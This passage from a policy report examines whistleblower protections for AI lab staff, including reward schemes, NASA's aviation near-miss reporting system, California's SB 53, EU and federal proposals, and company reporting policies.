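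The accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated the effect of Dodd–Frank's whistleblower rewards by comparing two groups of companies. Some companies already faced a similar scheme before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, so Dodd–Frank should have changed less for them. In 2022 Berger and Lee reported that the Act had reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies by 12 to 22% relative to this group. The estimate measures deterrence rather than how many employees came forward, but a company is presumably deterred because it expects somebody to report it.

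Other evidence also suggests that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers. They may also have other reasons to speak, such as a duty to patients, so money may not explain the whole gap.

A common objection to rewards is that they attract false or frivolous claims, and they do attract many tips. The SEC received about 24,980 in the 2024 financial year. It said more than 14,000 of them came from two people. It gave awards to 47 people that year, many for tips from earlier years, so these totals don't give a success rate, but most tips clearly earn nothing.

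How much harm bad tips do depends on how well the office can sort them. Suppose an office gets 100 tips a year without rewards, 40 of them true, and 400 with rewards, 80 of them true. If it can investigate every tip, rewards will double the number of problems it finds. If it can investigate only 100 and picks them at random, it will find about 20, half as many as it would without rewards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* reports complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. It also argues that false tips affect companies' behaviour mainly when the tips succeed. A company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it.

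Money might also weaken people's moral reasons for speaking, which nearly all the whistleblowers in the 30 cases seemed to have. In experiments, rewards generally make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but findings conflict on whether they displace moral motives. A whistleblower who receives a share of the penalty may also be tempted to let the wrongdoing grow before reporting it. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but it may be hard to prove when the whistleblower first knew.

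For AI labs, the bigger difficulty could be that the rewards would be too small. If a whistleblower stood to receive 30% of the maximum $1 million fine under California's SB 53, and thought she had an even chance of success, she would expect $150,000. That is less than the $200,000 that the employee in the earlier example expected to lose by criticising her company. Percentage-based rewards work best where penalties are very large, as they often are in securities fraud.

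### How pilots report near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

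In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of telling the FAA about their mistakes because it could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the person for more detail. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy, and removes names and other details that could identify anyone from the report. It publishes many reports in a database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can act on them.

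Reporting also brings limited immunity. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns from another source that the sender broke a rule, it can record a violation but will generally waive the fine or suspension if the sender reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally, and had no other violation in the past five years. The returned strip proves that they reported. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

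So a pilot who has drifted from her assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed is safer reporting it than saying nothing, which is the opposite of the situation in most workplaces.

People sent ASRS about 400 reports a month in its early years and now send around 100,000 a year. This is strong evidence that they are willing to use it, although some of the growth comes from airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward copies to NASA. It is much weaker evidence that ASRS has prevented accidents. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but the whole country got the system at once, so there is no comparison group, and many other things improved over the same period. Around the time of the TWA crash, for example, the FAA began requiring airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Individual ASRS alerts have led to repairs and clearer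 procedures, but it is hard to know how many of the problems they addressed would otherwise have caused a crash.

A similar system for AI could let the engineer report her 80% result while she was still unsure about it. An analyst might notice that staff at two other labs had reported the same weakness in their tests, just as TWA could have learned of United's near miss through a shared system. But removing her name might not hide her identity, because perhaps five people at her lab know how the pathogen test works, whereas tens of thousands of pilots fly for US airlines. She also needs protection from her employer more than from a regulator, so immunity would have to cover actions the company could take against her.

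### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In the 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Many people go to an outside channel only after an internal one has failed them. Bolsin followed a similar order in Bristol, writing to the chief executive years before he gave data to a government official.

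Organisations retaliated against 57 to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers. Between 27 and 37% suffered harassment, 20 to 30% lost their jobs unfairly, and at least four received death threats. The ranges reflect cases where the evidence was unclear. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% from speaking, and doubt that anyone would act had discouraged at least 40%. Only four sought anonymity, and all four got it at first, but two were later identified.

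*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* warns that its sample contains only successful, well-known cases. This could greatly exaggerate how common retaliation is. If organisations retaliated against 20% of all whistleblowers, and retaliation made a case six times as likely to become famous, then 60% of the famous cases would involve retaliation. The sample probably also understates how often whistleblowers stay anonymous, since a case with a named hero makes a better news story. The cases therefore show what can happen to a whistleblower better than they show how often it happens.

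### The outside measures compared

| Measure | What researchers measured | Result | Strength of evidence | Depends on courage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting NDAs | Employees' reviews of employers | Ratings down about 6%, mentions of harassment up 24%, less concealment of identity | Fair to good: compares states and industries, but only three states changed their laws | Partly |
| Limiting NDAs | Business-press articles | About 0.24 more per company per quarter | Fair: has a comparison group, but little direct evidence that employees were the source | Partly |
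| Limiting NDAs | Safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers | Significant increase | Fair: compares states | Partly |
| Banning retaliatory dismissal | Workplace injuries | Substantial fall | Fair: compares states, but the ban also protects compensation claims | Partly |
| More generous unemployment benefits | Safety complaints to OSHA | Increase | Fair: compares states | Partly |
| Press releases about violations | Tips to OSHA from nearby facilities | Up about 15% | Good: the cutoff made publicity close to random | Partly |
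| Rewards under Dodd–Frank | Accounting fraud | Down 12 to 22% | Fair: has a comparison group, but measures deterrence | Partly, though the money offsets some of the risk |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Reports received | About 400 a month at first, now around 100,000 a year | Strong evidence of use, very weak evidence of fewer accidents | Little, when reporting brings immunity |

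## What protection do AI lab staff have now, and is it the kind that works?

As of December 2026, employees of a Californian lab have fairly good legal protection if they report lawbreaking to a manager or a government official. They have less if they report a danger that breaks no law, and almost none if they go to the press. Nobody appears to have measured whether these protections make lab staff more likely to speak up.

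### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law protects some staff more than others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including of SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees" are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. These are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court might take that to mean a few people on the safety team, or everyone who works on information security, so many employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

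The danger also has to come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot drove 200 people to suicide one at a time, the deaths would not count, because they didn't happen in a single incident.

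A covered employee can report such a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The company can't use a contract to stop her. If it dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, it must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge who thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway should therefore still rule for her.

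This matters because the two sides usually disagree about the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a court could make the company produce its evidence.

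Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees.

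The law has some large gaps. It doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, although labs often use contractors to test models. Early drafts covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is a trivial amount for a large lab, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. An employee can use the internal channel if she reports in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to find out who sent an anonymous report.

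### New York, Europe and Congress

In New York, lab staff get most of their protection from the state's general whistleblower law, which is older than the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The general law covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI points out that serious harm to one person is enough to meet that standard.

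The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects people who go public after official channels have failed, or when the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, has had an online tool since November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The directive's terms are the best available, but it works through the laws of EU member states, so someone fired in San Francisco by a San Francisco company probably can't rely on it.

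No US federal law specifically protects AI staff who warn of a danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, showed no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

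The protections in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would help a lot. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to any member of Congress. The danger they report would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Those who won a case would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and employers could not make them give up these rights in a contract.

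The bill protects employees who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not those who report only the danger itself. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could then point to almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and threats to an employee's visa or shares.

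Shares could add more to an award than salary. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, loses $2 million in unvested shares, and wins her case after two years. Double back pay would be $1.6 million on her salary alone, or $5.6 million if the court also counted the shares as pay. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to treat such shares.

### What a stock-market listing adds

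Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. This gave its staff the protection of section 806 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Under that section, a listed company can't retaliate against an employee who tells a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress about what she reasonably believes is fraud against shareholders. Staff at Google and Meta already had this protection because both companies were listed.

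Two other rules, the SEC's reward scheme and its Rule 21F-17, applied before the listing but matter more now because a listed company makes many more statements to investors. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with the SEC, including with a confidentiality agreement.

However, securities law protects investors, who may not be harmed by a danger to the public. Suppose fixing a flaw in a safeguard would cost $100 million. That is less than 0.01% of the value of a company worth over $1 trillion, so the company could argue that investors wouldn't care. If someone exploited the flaw, the harm to the public could be thousands of times the cost of the fix. An employee has a much better case if the company told investors that the safeguard worked.

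Such laws can also fail people they seem to protect because of how they are worded. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes–Oxley whistleblower cases. Gitau and colleagues say that many failed because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress closed that gap in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court decided that the law also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. The 2014 ruling might help some evaluators who work under contract with Anthropic, but no court seems to have decided such a case.

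### The engineer's options

Suppose the engineer's company has published its system card with the 99% figure unchanged. She thinks the figure is misleading because her own result was 80%, but she doesn't know of any law the company has broken.

SB 53 may protect an employee who thinks a model card misleads the public about a model's dangers. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it lists help with biological weapons as one such risk. She can report the card if she has reasonable cause to believe it breaks this rule, even if the script she used to check it turns out to have a bug. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this is the first time the law has let employees correct a company's public safety claims, though only by telling the government.

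But the ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If she has never told anyone about her test, the company may have published the 99% figure honestly and broken no law. If she tells her manager and the company leaves the number unchanged, it will have a much harder time claiming good faith. So reporting internally first could strengthen a later report to the Attorney General.

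| Whom she tells | Her protection, if she is an employee in California |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Good, if she reasonably believes the card breaks the law, or if she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk |
| The anonymous internal channel | Similar, but perhaps five people know the test well enough to have sent the report |
| The Attorney General | Good, but the law doesn't guarantee confidentiality |
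| A member of Congress | Uncertain, because a member may not count as a "federal authority" |
| The SEC | Good, if she reasonably believes the company misled investors |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | None in SB 53. It depends on what the company allows |
| A journalist, or the public | None in SB 53 |

Her legal position would be much weaker if a few details changed. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not protect her. If the card said only that the model "generally refuses" such requests, she would need to be a covered employee and argue that the flaw itself was a catastrophic danger.

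Even when a covered employee is well protected, her report may achieve little. She could lawfully report a danger to the Attorney General, who can act if the company has broken the law but has no clear mandate to intervene if it hasn't.

### What the companies promise their staff

In mid-2025, OpenAI was the only major lab to have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published one in December 2025, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called partial because it covered only breaches of Anthropic's own safety rules. The table compares OpenAI's announcement of its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026) with the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

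| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees | Staff |
| About what | AI safety, laws, company policies | Possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| To whom | Managers, HR, Compliance, Legal, or a 24-hour Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who doesn't report to that officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| Who investigates | The Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams | The company, which must document its findings |
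| What the board hears | Certain issues may go to its audit committee | Quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not the company substantiated them |
| Feedback to the person reporting | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the scaling policy |
| Published statistics | None promised | None promised, though it may announce serious confirmed breaches |

Anthropic's rules for the board are stronger than OpenAI's. At the Countess of Chester, directors depended on executives to tell them about the doctors' concerns. A board that must be told about every report, including those the executives rejected, at least has a chance to disagree. OpenAI's policy covers more subjects, which matters because the engineer's 80% might not involve a breach of any scaling policy.

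Neither company promises an outside investigator. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that this could deter people from using a channel run by the legal team.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause exists. This addresses the worst part of OpenAI's old exit agreement. Staff still can't reveal confidential information, such as the engineer's 80%.

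Anthropic has also made a more unusual promise, to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a misleading version, the chance that at least one would object would be 87%. Their decisions probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely to be lower. But employees need much less courage to object to a document their employer has asked them to read than to call a hotline.

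Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) assessed it. Google's general code of conduct lets employees and its "extended workforce" raise concerns and forbids retaliation against them. Most other companies have promised little in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' frameworks on how far they supported a good risk culture, which includes staff being able to speak up. Eight scored 10% or less, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

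### Auditors and evaluators inside the labs

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are due.

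Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called the accord's commitments "morally binding". An employee can't sue a company for breaking a moral commitment, and SB 53 doesn't protect her if she takes a concern to the auditor. OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October show why she might want that protection.

Evaluators could still be a very good channel. They understand the technology and can approach staff instead of waiting for a call. If they interviewed thirty randomly chosen people and asked each one which test result worried them most, the engineer could mention her 80% without starting the conversation. The company would know that she had talked to the evaluators, but not that she had mentioned the result. This resembles the briefings in operating rooms.

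Three bills in Congress would go further than the accord, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. A federal evaluator would presumably be a "federal authority" under SB 53, so covered employees in California could make a legally protected report to someone on site. Independent evaluators would have the same status only if a new law gave it to them. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

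Evaluators need protection too. The federal whistleblower bill defines an employer as whoever pays a person for work, so it would not protect METR's staff from retaliation by a lab that gives METR access without paying it. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress similarly extended protection to employees of federal contractors in 2013.

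### Secrets and false alarms

The labs have a reasonable case for limiting what staff can disclose. OpenAI says that because its technology matters for national security, its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. A spy or a competitor's informant could also claim to be a whistleblower.

SB 53 already meets much of this objection by protecting only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The federal bill protects only lawful acts, so it wouldn't excuse someone who broke into an executive's email to find evidence. A regulator could reduce the risk further by taking a short description first and asking for technical details only if it needs them, over a secure system. The regulator would also need staff who can understand those details, and the Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies still have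 to build this expertise.

Labs can also reasonably worry about false reports. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a danger and then call her dismissal retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would make this easier by having courts presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of her report. The company could rebut the presumption with dated records showing that her work was poor before she made the report. This burden seems fair, since a large company keeps such records anyway and an employee usually has no access to them.

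Labs could prevent some mistaken reports by telling staff which incidents the company has already reported to the state. Under SB 53, a company must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An employee who doesn't know the company has done so may report the same incident to the Attorney General.

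### How much of this has anyone tested?

There is no direct evidence from any AI lab that any of these provisions makes staff speak up, but several resemble measures that researchers have tested elsewhere.

| Provision | Closest measure tested elsewhere | Evidence that it would work at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on retaliation | State bans on retaliatory dismissal | By analogy, fair |
| Limits on secrecy contracts | State limits on NDAs | By analogy. Fairly good for Anthropic's promise on public criticism, weaker for SB 53, which covers only officials and colleagues |
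| Anonymous internal channels | Corporate hotlines | By analogy, weak |
| Monthly updates, and quarterly reports to directors | None | Absent |
| The Attorney General's yearly summary | Press releases about safety violations | By analogy, weak, because the summary is anonymised |
| SEC rewards and protection | Dodd–Frank rewards | Direct for accounting fraud at listed companies, absent for AI safety |
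| The AI Office's reporting tool | The Aviation Safety Reporting System | By analogy, weak, because the AI Office also punishes companies |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Reviews of hospital records, briefings in operating rooms | By analogy for finding problems, absent for making staff speak |

Most of the legal provisions reduce *C*, what an employee expects to lose by speaking. Far fewer raise *p*, the chance that speaking changes anything. Monthly updates and reports to directors might raise it, but nobody has tested these provisions. The measures with the best evidence of reducing harm in hospitals were scheduled conversations that everyone had to join, and SB 53 doesn't require labs to hold any.

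A lab could measure some of SB 53's effect with records it already has, because the law has protected its employees, but not its contractors, since January 2026. Suppose safety concerns from employees who test models rose from 6 per 100 people in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while concerns from contractors doing similar work rose from 5 to 6. The law might then account for about 3 of the 4 extra concerns per 100 employees. The comparison would fail if the lab had also changed its own policy for employees that year, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly did.

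### Figures that would show whether a channel works

As with the NHS guardians, the total number of reports reveals little. A lab could publish five more useful figures each year without revealing any secrets:

- how many safety concerns staff raised per 100 employees and per 100 contractors, separately from complaints about pay or colleagues
- what share of people got a substantive answer within 30 days
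- what share of the concerns led the company to change a test, a document or a decision
- what share of the people who raised a concern still worked there a year later, compared with similar colleagues who hadn't
- what share of problems that an outside reviewer found in a random sample of records had already been reported by staff

The last figure matters most because it estimates the reporting rate itself. It is also the only one that requires an outsider with access to the lab's records. The auditors due by the end of December could have that access.

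The fourth would show whether people are right to be afraid, but the numbers at one lab would be small. If 6 of 40 people who raised safety concerns (15%) left within a year, compared with 7% of similar colleagues, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Pooling several labs or several years would give a clearer answer. Someone outside the company should do the matching, since staff may not want their employer to keep a list of everyone who complained.
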